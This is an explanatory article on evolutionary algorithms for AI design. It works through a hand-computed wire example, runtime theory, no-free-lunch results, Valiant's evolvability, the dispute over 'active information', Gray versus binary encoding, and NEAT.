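# Evolutionary algorithms as a way to design AI: what they can and cannot discover

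## What does an evolutionary algorithm do, and what do people fix before it starts?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It makes varied copies of a set of candidate designs, tests the copies and keeps the better ones, then repeats this until time runs out or a design is good enough. Genetic algorithms are the best-known kind. Engineers have used the method to design nozzles, antennas and circuits, and AI researchers have used it to design neural network layouts, learning rules and programs.

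*Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) explains why evolution appealed to AI researchers. Many had come to think that the rules behind intelligence were too complex to write out from the top down, and evolution offered a way to get complex behaviour from simple rules. Someone who can test a design but doesn't know how to build a good one can still run an evolutionary search. It is harder to say whether the search can produce anything its makers did not in some sense already put there, but much of the answer depends on what they decide before the run begins.

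### The loop

Every run needs an encoding, also called a representation, which is the format in which people write a design down so that a program can vary it. The description is the genotype, by analogy with genes, and the working design built from it is the phenotype. *Evolutionary Computing*, by Eiben and Schoenauer, explains that separating the two is practical because random changes can be hard or impossible to make to a complicated object directly, but are easy to make to a string of bits or a list of numbers. Some encodings list every part of a design, and others give rules for building it. The search space is the set of designs that the encoding can express.

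The loop begins with a population, usually a random sample of the search space. An evaluator, which may be a formula, a simulation or a physical measurement, scores each member on the objective, also called the fitness function.

The algorithm then selects parents by score. Under the old roulette-wheel method, a design's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Eiben and Schoenauer warn that one outstanding design can then take over the population very quickly. They describe tournament selection, which draws a few designs at random and takes the best of them, as the more common choice. Weak designs usually keep some chance of becoming parents.

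The algorithm creates new designs through crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and mutation, which changes one design at random. In the last step, replacement, it chooses which designs survive. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) distinguishes two versions of this step. In "plus" selection, the best designs survive from a combined pool of parents and offspring, so the algorithm never loses its best design, but it can stagnate. In "comma" selection, the algorithm discards all the parents, however good, and only offspring can survive, so its best design can get worse from one generation to the next.

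Selection improves quality but reduces variety, which mutation and crossover restore. If variety falls too early, the population clusters in one small region of the search space, and the run keeps testing nearly identical designs. Selection also gives the search its direction. Beyer and Schwefel note that when every offspring becomes a parent, the population performs a random walk.

### One generation by hand

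In this example, a wire lies flat on a surface and then bends upward. Four bits give the length of the raised arm, from 0 to 15 cm. Four more give its angle to the surface, from 0° to 90° in steps of 6°. The tip should reach both far out and high up, so the objective is horizontal reach times height. An arm of L cm at angle θ then scores (L cos θ) × (L sin θ) = ½L² sin 2θ. The table shows one generation of a population of four.

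| Design | String | Arm | Angle | Score | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0110 0011 | 6 cm | 18° | 10.6 | random |
| B | 1100 1101 | 12 cm | 78° | 29.3 | random |
| C | 1001 0110 | 9 cm | 36° | 38.5 | random |
| D | 0011 1000 | 3 cm | 48° | 4.5 | random |
| E | 1100 0110 | 12 cm | 36° | 68.5 | crossover of B and C |
| F | 1001 1101 | 9 cm | 78° | 16.5 | crossover of B and C |
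| G | 1101 0110 | 13 cm | 36° | 80.4 | C with one bit flipped |
| H | 0100 0011 | 4 cm | 18° | 4.7 | A with one bit flipped |

Roulette-wheel selection gives C a 46% chance each time the program draws a parent, B 35%, A 13% and D 5%. Suppose the program first draws B and C. Crossover after the fourth bit combines B's long arm with C's moderate angle, and the resulting child, E, performs better than both parents. The other child, F, gets C's short arm and B's steep angle and performs worse than either parent.

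The second draw is C and A. No crossover happens this time, so the program copies them. Mutation then gives each bit a chance of, say, 1 in 16 of flipping, which makes about two flips per generation across the 32 bits. (Real rates are usually much lower; Mitchell's example is 0.001 per bit.) Here, one flip adds 4 cm to the copy of C, and the other takes 2 cm off the copy of A. D leaves no descendants. The four children replace the four parents, and the average score goes from 20.7 to 42.5.

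Flipping two more bits in G would give a 15 cm arm at 42°, which scores 111.9, and no string does better. The ideal angle is 45°, but the encoding jumps from 42° to 48°. A 16 cm arm at 45° would score 128, but no mutation can produce one, because four bits can't encode a length above 15 cm. No mutation can add a second arm either, because no bit represents one. Eight bits allow 2⁸ = 256 designs, and crossover and mutation can't produce any others.

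A computer could score all 256 wires in an instant, so searching them doesn't require evolution. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, says that checking every design stops being easy at around 30 bits, which real encodings soon exceed. Mitchell describes how Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. Axelrod's strategies remembered the last three rounds, which made 64 possible histories. Each strategy needed one bit per history, plus six bits for an imaginary past to start from. These 70 bits allowed about 10²¹ strategies, which he searched with a population of twenty. His search could not find a strategy that remembers four rounds, just as the wire search cannot find a 16 cm arm.

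### From Turing to genetic programming

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1948 report, quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, Alan Turing mentioned a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as its criterion. Turing (1950) then applied the idea to machine intelligence. He suggested building a simple "child machine" instead of programming an adult mind. The experimenter would teach the machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. In this analogy, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

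Turing hoped this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that fixes it, without waiting for a helpful mutation to occur by chance. In the following decades, most mutations were made without this kind of diagnosis. Language models can now write the altered candidates themselves, as Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026) describe in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, and this approach is closer to Turing's version.

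Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel came to the idea as students at the Technical University of Berlin, working with physical objects rather than simulations. In June 1964 they tried it on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. The method had only two rules, according to Beyer and Schwefel (Schwefel is writing about his own work here). The students changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random. They kept the change if the device did no worse and otherwise undid it. This beat both adjusting one variable at a time and following the local slope.

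Schwefel then worked on a nozzle for hot water that partly turns to steam as it passes through. According to TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES*, he assembled each nozzle from conical segments 10 mm long. The genotype listed the number of segments before and after the throat, the nozzle's narrowest point, and the diameter at each joint. The inlet diameter stayed at 32 mm and the throat at 6 mm, while mutation changed the other diameters in steps of 2 mm. Mutation could also duplicate or delete segments, so the number of variables changed during the run. The objective was thrust, and because no simulation existed, every evaluation was a physical experiment. The winning shape was strange and unexpectedly good, and Beyer and Schwefel say it took a while before anyone understood why it worked.

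In the United States, John Holland developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan during the 1960s and 1970s. Holland was mainly interested in adaptation in nature, and the 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* presented the algorithm as an abstract model of that process, using strings of bits as chromosomes. Meanwhile, Lawrence Fogel was evolving finite-state machines, simple devices that move between a fixed number of states. Eiben and Schoenauer write that these schools worked separately for about fifteen years, and that researchers began to treat them as versions of one technology only in the early 1990s.

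John Koza's genetic programming, set out in a 1992 book, joined them at about that time. Its genotype is a program. In *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, Koza and Poli write each program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs or constants at the leaves. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one. The solution can therefore change size and shape during the run, up to a maximum the user sets. The search space is far larger than with eight bits, but people still choose what goes into it.

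### What people settle in advance

Before a run starts, people normally set the encoding, the variation operators, the objective, the evaluator, the starting population and the computing budget.

Koza and Poli's checklist for genetic programming has five steps and covers most of the same choices. The user chooses the inputs and constants that a program may contain, the operations it may use, the fitness measure, the settings of the run, and the rule for stopping and choosing a result. The inputs, constants and operations define the search space. In their worked example, the target is x² + x + 1 between −1 and +1, and the permitted operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With those operations, a run could approximate a sine curve but never return the sine function itself. Once the run starts, the user usually does nothing except perhaps decide when to stop it.

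The objective and the evaluator are easy to confuse. In the wire example, the objective is reach times height, and the evaluator is a formula. Someone could bend real wires and measure them with a ruler instead, which would change the evaluator but not the objective. The scores would differ because real wire sags and springs back.

According to Eiben and Schoenauer, evaluation also takes up 99% of the computation in most real problems, so the search usually stops after a fixed amount of computing time or a fixed number of tests. Whitley gives an example in which each test takes an hour. Running a population of 200 for about 50 generations then requires 10,000 tests, which take more than a year.

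The starting population need not be random. People sometimes seed it with designs they already know to be good, though Eiben and Schoenauer caution that "no bias is better than a wrong bias". People also choose the operators' settings, such as the population size, the mutation rate and the strength of selection. The effects of these settings are hard to predict, and Eiben and Schoenauer say most researchers find workable values by trial, with dozens of runs for each combination. A published run may therefore come after a manual search for good settings. Evolution strategies, the Berlin branch of the field, automate part of this search by storing the size of the mutations in the genotype, where selection can act on it too. Even there, Beyer and Schwefel note, the numbers of parents and offspring stay constant through the run.

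People do not have to work out the solution, or even describe the problem in full, before an evolutionary algorithm starts. According to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* emphasized that natural selection removes the need to specify in advance every feature of a problem and every action required to solve it. But *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) finds that practitioners must still put substantial effort into choosing, configuring and designing their algorithms. Using a language model to generate the candidates does not remove all of this preparation. In *EvoX* (2026), which does this, the search still runs with an evaluator made for the task and a fixed number of evaluations.

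### Three meanings of "beyond"

When someone reports that an evolved system went beyond its initial parameters, the claim can mean three quite different things.

It may mean that the final design is better than anything in the starting population, which is routine. The wire's best score rose from 38.5 to 80.4 in one generation. Koza and Poli describe the random first generation as a blind search of the space that typically produces very poor programs. They use it as a baseline for judging later generations, so a run that cannot beat it has failed.

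An evolutionary algorithm can produce results that its designers did not expect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts of such results, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted. It defines a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, experience or theory. Because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and published the best ones, the collection shows that surprises happen but not how often. Whether a result is surprising also depends as much on the designer as on the algorithm, because a better-informed designer might have predicted some of these results.

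The surprises are still real. Turing answered the objection that a machine can never do anything new by writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He thought the objection wrongly assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. A person can write an encoding in an afternoon and have no idea which of its 10²¹ strings is best. Schwefel's nozzle surprised everyone, even though it was a list of diameters in a format he had chosen.

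The strongest claim about a run, that it produced a design the encoding cannot express, cannot be true of the loop described so far. Every member of the starting population is in the search space. Mutation and crossover turn strings in the encoding into other strings in the encoding, and selection only picks among existing strings, so every later generation is in the search space too. Practitioners arrange this on purpose. Koza and Poli's operators, for example, are built so that every offspring is a valid program made of the permitted ingredients. The same holds when designs can vary in length. Schwefel's mutations could add segments to a nozzle, but the rule for adding them was set before the run, so the search space included the longer nozzles from the start.

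The argument has two exceptions. The encoding can change, either because a person rewrites it partway through the run or because the system can rewrite it. Or the evaluator can respond to properties that the encoding does not describe. A formula for the wire uses only length and angle, but a ruler measurement of a real wire also depends on its stiffness, so selection would favour strings whose wires sag less, though no bit records sagging. Similarly, the nozzle's genotype held only segment counts and diameters, but its thrust on the test bench depended on a supersonic mixture of water and steam, far from equilibrium. Nobody involved yet understood that mixture, but the run selected shapes that made good use of it.

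## Does mathematics limit what evolutionary search can find?

An evolutionary algorithm cannot leave its search space, but it can usually reach every design inside it given unlimited time. In practice, the main limit is time. Mathematicians have calculated how long the search takes on some simple problems. The same algorithm can solve one in about a second but need far longer than the age of the universe to solve another of the same size. Related theorems have contributed to a dispute over whether an evolutionary search ever returns anything that its programmers didn't put in.

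### Every design is within reach

Mutation usually flips each bit independently, with a fixed probability p. To turn one string of l bits into another, it has to flip the k bits where the two differ and leave the rest unchanged, which happens with probability p^k × (1 − p)^(l−k). This probability can be tiny, but it is never zero. In the wire example, the best wire of the second generation differs from the best possible wire in two of its eight bits. With p = 1/16, mutation turns it into the best possible wire about once in 377 attempts. For a wire that is wrong in all eight bits, this takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average.

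*Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) studies the standard genetic algorithm, in which each new generation completely replaces the old one. Whatever the current population looks like, the next generation has at least some minimum chance of containing the best string, so a run that goes on forever finds it with probability 1. But each generation also has some minimum chance of losing the best string, for example through an unlucky mutation. The run therefore finds and loses it infinitely often, and the chance that the current population contains it does not tend to 1. The wire run has this defect because it discarded all four parents. Keeping a copy of the best design found so far fixes the problem. Rudolph proved that the chance of holding the best string then tends to 1, even if the stored copy takes no part in breeding.

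The guarantee depends on mutation being able to make any change in one step. A search that flips exactly one bit at a time and rejects anything worse can get stuck forever on a design that no single flip improves.

Rudolph thought the guarantee of eventually finding the best string had no practical interest, because listing every string in a finite space also finds it. Drawing strings at random has the same guarantee. A useful theorem also has to give the time the search takes.

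### Waiting times

Theorists measure running time in evaluations. The algorithm they know best copies a single parent, flips each of the copy's n bits with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with this child if the child scores at least as well. Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener published the standard analysis in 2002. In the examples below, n is 100, so the search space contains 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

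Suppose the score is the number of ones in the string. Wegener (2000), in *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms*, bounds the time by dividing the search into levels. If i bits are still zero, flipping any one of them and nothing else raises the score. Each of these mutations has probability (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. The chance of an improvement is therefore at least i/(en), so the average wait for one is at most en/i evaluations. For n = 100, this bound is about 5 evaluations when 50 zeros are left and 272 when one is left. Adding the bounds for every i from n down to 1 gives en(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), usually written e·n·Hₙ. For n = 100, the total is about 1,410 evaluations, or roughly one for every 10²⁷ possible strings. The true average is lower because a random start already has about half its bits right.

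Requiring the bits to come right in a fixed order doesn't matter much. If the score counts only the ones before the first zero, flipping that zero always raises it. Each of the 100 levels therefore takes at most e·n evaluations on average, for a total of at most e·n², or about 27,000.

The search takes much longer if there is a gap in the scores just below the best string. Suppose the score counts ones up to 95, strings with 96 to 99 ones score worse than all the others, and the string of 100 ones is still the best. The search climbs to 95 ones as before, but then it has to flip the five remaining zeros in a single mutation without changing the other 95 bits. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (Doerr, 2018) gives the chance of a jump over k bits in a string of n bits as n^(−k) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k). For five bits, the average wait is 2.6 × 10¹⁰ evaluations, and each further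 bit in the gap makes it about a hundred times longer.

If only the string of 100 ones scores above zero, the search has no score differences to guide it and moves at random. Doerr (2020) reports in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* that it then takes close to 1.58 × 2ⁿ tries on average, where n is the length of the string (here 100). That is worse than random search, which takes 2ⁿ tries on average. The extra 58% arises because about 37% of mutations flip no bits, so the search tests the parent string again.

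A score can also lead the search away from the best solution. Wegener, in *On the design and analysis of evolutionary algorithms*, describes a trap function in which each 1 in the string lowers the score by a point, except that the string of all 1s scores best. On a 100-bit string, the search almost always reaches all 0s and then has to flip all 100 bits at once, which takes about 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, evaluations. Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved that this algorithm needs at most nⁿ evaluations on average for any problem with n bits, so it cannot do worse than this.

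| Score of a 100-bit string | Average number of evaluations | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones | at most 1,410 | 1.4 seconds |
| Number of ones before the first zero | at most 27,000 | 27 seconds |
| Number of ones, with a five-bit gap | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10 months |
| One string scores, the rest don't | 2 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |
| Trap | about 10²⁰⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁸⁹ years |
| Random search, on the first five rows alike | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

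Averages like these can mislead. Wegener also discusses a score which, for 100 bits, is the square of (number of ones − 49⅔). It has two peaks, all zeros and all ones, and the second is slightly higher. About half of all runs climb the lower peak and would need something like 10²⁰⁰ evaluations to leave it, so the average is enormous. The other half finish about as fast as if the score were just the number of ones, so a search restarted every few thousand evaluations should succeed by about the second attempt.

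An uphill path does not guarantee a quick search either. Wegener reports counterexamples to some researchers' conjecture that the one-parent algorithm is efficient whenever every string except the best has a better neighbour one flip away. In these counterexamples, the uphill path passes through exponentially many strings and the only shortcuts require many simultaneous flips, so the expected time also grows exponentially.

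Changing the algorithm can greatly shorten the waits. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017) found in *Fast Genetic Algorithms* that the best mutation rate for a gap of m bits is about m/n instead of the usual 1/n. With the higher rate, the jump in the five-bit example takes about five days instead of ten months. But choosing that rate requires knowing the size of the gap, and no rate suits every problem. Kelley (2026) proved that for any mutation rate between 0 and 1 there is a problem whose best rate lies arbitrarily close to it.

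Crossover can help even more. Suppose a whole population has reached the edge of the gap, and two of its members have their five zeros in entirely different places. They differ in ten positions, and one parent has a one in each. A crossover that takes each bit from either parent at random collects all ten ones with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about once in a thousand attempts. Jansen and Wegener proved that a search with occasional crossover gets past a gap of fixed size m in time proportional to at most n² log n, while mutation alone needs roughly n^m. The population has to stay varied enough to supply such parents.

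### Which functions can evolve

Theorists built these scores to be easy to analyse, and few real design problems look like them. In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant asked more broadly which kinds of mechanism can evolve with realistic populations and in realistic time.

A mechanism in Valiant's model has n inputs, each on or off, and its response is also on or off. A cell that makes one protein only when certain others are present is an example. For every combination of inputs x there is a best response f(x). The current mechanism r earns a point when its response matches f and loses a point when it doesn't, and its performance is the average over the conditions it meets:

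Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

Here D(x) is the frequency of condition x, and "on" and "off" count as +1 and −1. A perfect mechanism scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

Each generation contains a limited number of mutants, and each is tested under a limited number of conditions. If some mutants do clearly better than the current mechanism, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that does about equally well may replace it. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process gets within any chosen error ε of any function in the class, from any starting point, with probability above 1 − ε. The population, the number of generations and the number of tests may grow only polynomially in n and 1/ε, like n² but not like 2ⁿ.

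Simple "and" rules, such as "respond if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all on", pass this test when all combinations of inputs are equally common. Mutation adds an input to the rule, removes one or swaps one for another, which allows about n² mutants. An irrelevant input can help at first. With the example rule as the target, a rule with no inputs always responds, so it is wrong in seven cases out of eight. Adding input 4, which is not in the target, cuts the errors to one half, because the target rarely responds and the new rule responds less often than the old one. Later mutations can swap the wrong input out. Valiant proved the same for "or" rules. For functions with numerical inputs and outputs, *Distribution Free Evolvability of Polynomial Functions over all Convex Loss Functions* (Paul Valiant, 2011) showed that linear functions and polynomials of fixed degree can evolve whatever the distribution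 of conditions.

Selection cannot guide evolution toward a parity rule, which responds when an odd number of the inputs in some chosen set are on. Suppose the target depends on 20 inputs out of 100, and a mutant uses 19 of them. The missing input is on half the time and reverses the correct answer whenever it is on, so the mutant is right exactly half the time. It scores 0, the same as a rule that uses none of the right inputs. Mutation has to produce the exact set by chance before selection can favor it.

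Writing the mechanism in a different format doesn't help, because the squares of any mechanism's correlations with all 2ⁿ parity rules add up to 1. When n = 100, a mechanism can therefore score 0.1 or more on at most 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible targets. A score near zero rules out only those few targets, so the search needs an exponential number of tests.

Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example pairs one combination of inputs with the correct response, which gives a linear equation about which inputs matter. Slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for all 100 unknowns. Selection can't use this method because it acts on the average score, and the average doesn't record which cases went wrong.

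Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable in Valiant's sense exactly when an algorithm can learn it from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the algorithm proposes a function and receives only an estimate of its correlation with the target. Any learning method that uses only these queries can be converted into an evolutionary algorithm, though sometimes a contrived one. Researchers have proposed several variants of the model, and Feldman, in *Robustness of Evolvability*, called their relative power one of the main open problems. Experimental work on the model is less advanced than the theory. In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated the model on six classes of functions and described the model as still largely untested.

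In Valiant's account, complicated mechanisms can still evolve through a series of stages, in which the environment and the results of earlier stages happen to make each new target evolvable. For example, suppose the environment first rewards the parity of two inputs, then of three, and so on up to twenty. After the first stage, each new target adds only one input, and there are fewer than a hundred to try. Evolution can therefore reach the twenty-input rule in stages, even though that rule could not evolve as a single target.

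### No free lunch

An algorithm that is quick on one problem can be hopeless on another, and Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem assumes a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores, and each way of assigning scores to designs counts as a problem. A search tests designs one at a time, never the same one twice, and uses the results so far to choose the next. Its performance may be any measure that depends only on the sequence of scores it has found. On average, after any given number of tests, an evolutionary algorithm does no better than random search, or than a search that deliberately stays close to the worst design found so far.

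The proof works because, if every assignment of scores is equally likely, the scores of the tested designs carry no information about the untested ones.

Few people need to solve every possible problem, so it matters which smaller sets the result also holds for. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved a sharper theorem in 2001, which Igel and Toussaint (2004) set out in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, all searches perform equally well on it on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any problem's scores among its designs always gives another problem in the set. A closed set that contains counting ones must therefore also contain every scrambled version of it. In nearly all of those versions, the neighbours of a good string are no better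 than other strings.

A small example shows how the condition works. Exactly one of the four two-bit strings (00, 01, 10 and 11) wins, and each is equally likely to be the winner. Each possible winner defines a different problem, and the set of four problems is closed under permutation. Any search that never tests a string twice finds the winner after one, two, three or four tests, depending on the problem, and averages 2.5. Now suppose that 11 never wins. The set of three remaining problems is not closed under permutation. A search that leaves 11 until last averages 2 tests, while one that begins with 11 averages 3. Someone who knows that 11 never wins can design the better search without knowing which string will win.

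Closed sets of problems are rare. With four strings and two possible scores, Igel and Toussaint's formula makes 31 of the 65,535 sets closed. With eight strings, 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets are closed. Rarity alone proves little, since the problems that engineers face aren't a random draw. Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that closure fails under many ordinary restrictions on neighbouring designs, such as a rule that the best design never sits next to the worst, or a limit on the number of separate peaks. Real design problems often have this kind of structure. Widening a nozzle by 2 mm at one joint usually changes its thrust a little, and seldom turns the best nozzle into the worst.

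They also covered the case where problems are not equally likely. The searches then tie only if any two problems that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability, and a probability distribution picked at random satisfies this with probability zero. If the searches don't tie, some search beats another on the set in question, but the theorem doesn't show that the evolutionary algorithm is the better one.

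### Does the search return only what people put in?

Marshall and Hinton (2009) summarise the no-free-lunch results as showing that, without any information about the problem, no black-box method can be expected to beat random search. William Dembski, a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design, went much further in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, arguing that evolutionary search cannot create the kind of information found in living things and can only pass on what an intelligent source has supplied.

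In 2009 Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks proposed a measure of that supply. Let p be the chance that random search succeeds within a given number of tests, and q the chance that the search under study does. They call log₂(q/p), measured in bits, the search's "active information".

In the counting-ones example, the search needs at most 1,410 evaluations on average, by the bound worked out earlier. It must therefore finish within twice that number, 2,820, in at least half its runs, so q is at least 0.5. Random search gets 2,820 draws from 2¹⁰⁰ strings, so p is about 2.2 × 10⁻²⁷. The active information is then at least 87.5 bits. The difficulty of the whole task, log₂(1/p), is 88.5 bits, so by this accounting almost none of the success was luck.

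Dembski and Marks argue that such bits come from whoever built the search, and in this case they have a point. The score counts matches with a string of ones, so its author knew the answer. The same is true of Richard Dawkins's program that evolves a line from *Hamlet* by counting correct letters.

But the measure only compares two success rates, and it is the same whether or not the programmer knows the answer. Suppose a stranger tosses a coin 100 times, keeps the results secret and reports only how many bits of each guess are right. The algorithm treats ones and zeros alike, so the bound of 1,410 evaluations still holds and the active information is still at least 87.5 bits. The information about the target comes from the scores, each of which takes one of 101 values and so can carry up to 6.7 bits. The programmer contributes a method that works well when similar strings have similar scores.

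In that example the stranger still knows the string, but nobody knew the best shape for Schwefel's nozzle. The information missing from his encoding and objective therefore had to come from the thrust measurements.

Several critics objected to Dembski's use of the no-free-lunch theorem. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2007 that nothing justifies treating every assignment of fitness to DNA sequences as equally likely. If that assumption held, changing one letter of an organism's DNA would be as disastrous as replacing its whole genome with random letters, and real mutations don't behave that way. The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein argued in the same year that ordinary physics makes real fitness vary far more smoothly between similar DNA sequences than it does in the theorem's average case. Wolpert also said that Dembski had misapplied the theorem, according to Wikipedia's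 *No-free-lunch theorem*.

Dembski and Marks answer that the match between a search and its problem also needs a source. They proved that finding a search good enough to solve a problem is, on average, at least as hard as solving the problem directly. But that average treats all possible searches as equally likely, which repeats the disputed assumption at the level of searches. Why the world is regular enough for search to work is still a real question. However, an engineer who designs a nozzle from experience relies on the same regularities, and nobody would say that the design was therefore known in advance.

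The defensible part of the claim is that a search beats chance only if it suits the problem. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) shows how much a well-matched search can achieve without anyone knowing the solution. Language models received the definition of a class of problems and had to design a search for it, with a computer-checked proof of its running time. Nobody ran the candidate algorithms to compare them. In 12 of 15 runs, across eight classes, the models produced such a proof. In nine of those 12, the proven running time was polynomial and did not depend on computation that the theory leaves uncounted. On one class, the one-parent algorithm needs exponential time, while the new search needs on average at most a constant times n² evaluations. The models could use the definition of the class, but the search had to test strings to find out which problem in the class it was solving.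 The proof covers every problem in the class.

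## How does the choice of encoding shape what can emerge?

An encoding rules out some designs, as the wire's eight bits ruled out a 16 cm arm. It also determines how many mutations separate the remaining designs, so two encodings of the same designs can lead to very different searches.

### Seven and eight

In plain binary, an arm of 7 cm is 0111 and an arm of 8 cm is 1000, so lengthening the arm by one centimetre requires flipping all four bits. Researchers call this a Hamming cliff, after the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings differ. At the wire example's mutation rate of 1 in 16, a 7 cm wire turns into an 8 cm wire with the same angle about once in 85,000 copies.

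Gray code orders the strings so that consecutive numbers always differ in one bit. Seven becomes 0100 and eight becomes 1100, so the change from one to the other now happens about once in 25 copies. Both codes cover every length from 0 to 15 cm, so switching to Gray code doesn't change which wires are possible.

A small change in a Gray-coded string can make a large change in the design, and on average the changes are as large as in plain binary. *An analysis of the locality of binary representations* calculates how far a number moves when one random bit flips. For five-bit numbers, the average is 6.2 in both codes, and no other one-to-one code has a lower average. Flipping the first bit of 0000 changes 0 into 15 in Gray code, but into 8 in plain binary. With Gray code, though, some single flip always moves the number one step towards any target, so a search that flips one bit at a time can't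 get stuck if the score rises steadily towards one best value.

The same work tested this with numbers from 0 to 31, where the score fell by one point for each unit of distance from a target. The search flipped one bit at a time and sometimes accepted a worse number, but less often as the run went on. When the target was 15, about 40% of the plain binary runs ended at 16, while all the Gray code runs reached the target. In binary, 16 is 10000, and the numbers one flip away (0, 17, 18, 20 and 24) are all farther from 15. When the target was 31, plain binary did as well as Gray code. Even a code designed to make the average flip move the number as far as possible, by 16 compared with 6.2 in plain binary, beat plain binary when the target was 15.

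Caruana and Schaffer (1988), in *Representation and Hidden Bias*, found that Gray code generally did better than binary in their experiments. They described the Hamming cliff as one case of a hidden bias, which arises from how a search method and an encoding interact. Whitley and Rana (1997), in *Representation, Search and Genetic Algorithms*, proved that Gray code creates fewer dead ends on average, provided the problem doesn't have too many separate valleys. But *An analysis of Gray versus binary encoding in genetic search* (2003) found little difference between the codes over all possible problems, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest.

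Every problem has an ideal encoding, which assigns bit strings to designs so that a better design always has at least as many ones as a worse one. The search is then as easy as maximizing the number of ones. But nobody can build that encoding without first scoring every design, which would already identify the best one.

### An encoding that can grow

For neural networks, size also matters when choosing an encoding. A network consists of simple units joined by links, and each link has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A direct encoding lists every unit and link. The simplest version is a string with one bit for each possible link. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) points out that the string's length grows with the square of the number of units, so 10 units need 100 bits and 1,000 units need a million. Someone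 also has to choose the maximum number of units before the run, and repeat the experiment if that maximum turns out to be too small.

Crossover causes further trouble. Suppose two parents have the same three inner units, but one lists them as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. The parents behave identically, but swapping their first entries gives C, B, C and A, B, A, so each child is missing one of the three units. Three units allow six orderings of the same network, and ten allow more than 3.6 million. Networks of different sizes are even harder to combine, because the gene in a given position may do something different in each parent. Some researchers gave up on crossover for this reason.

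Stanley and Miikkulainen's method, NEAT, gives each gene a number when it first appears, and descendants keep that number. These historical markings let the program line up genes that share an origin, wherever they are in the two lists. The child inherits each matching gene from one parent or the other, and the unmatched genes from the parent with the higher score.

NEAT starts with very small networks, and mutation adds units and links. A new unit usually lowers a network's fitness until the unit's weights have adjusted over some generations, and selection would normally remove the network before then. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species whose members share fitness, so a network with a new structure at first competes mainly with similar networks.

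The method's main test was pole balancing, in which a network keeps poles upright on a cart by pushing the cart back and forth. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues had solved the hardest version in 1996 by evolving the network's structure, and argued that this saved people from having to guess it. Then Faustino Gomez and Miikkulainen solved the same problem five times faster without evolving the structure. Their program restarted with a random number of inner units whenever it got stuck. NEAT was five times faster than their program and 25 times faster than Gruau's method. Evolving the structure was therefore not an advantage in itself. Stanley and Miikkulainen removed NEAT's components one at a time and found that it needed the markings, the species and the small start together.

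UT Austin's *NEAT* describes the networks as having unbounded complexity, and in that sense the encoding doesn't fix their size. But the experimenter still supplies their inputs and outputs, so no mutation can give the cart a new sensor, just as no mutation gave Schwefel's nozzle a second throat. A larger space also takes longer to search. Stanley (2004), in *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification*, warns that evolution may be unable to find a network that can solve a task, even if one exists, because there are so many weights to search. Growing the networks helps because the early generations have only a few weights to set.

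### Rules instead of lists

An indirect encoding gives rules for building a design, and the same rule can act in many places. Suppose a table's genotype instead lists four leg lengths separately. Lengthening one leg tilts the table and lowers its score, and making the table taller but still level takes four matching mutations. If a single rule builds all four legs, one mutation raises the whole table.

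In 2001 Gregory Hornby and Jordan Pollack compared the two kinds of encoding by evolving tables on a computer. One encoding listed the building instructions directly, while the other generated them from rewriting rules that could use the same instructions repeatedly. The rule-built tables scored higher, and the search found them faster. In *Functional Scalability through Generative Representations*, Hornby (2004) argues that reusing parts captures some of the dependencies within a design, such as the one between a table's legs.

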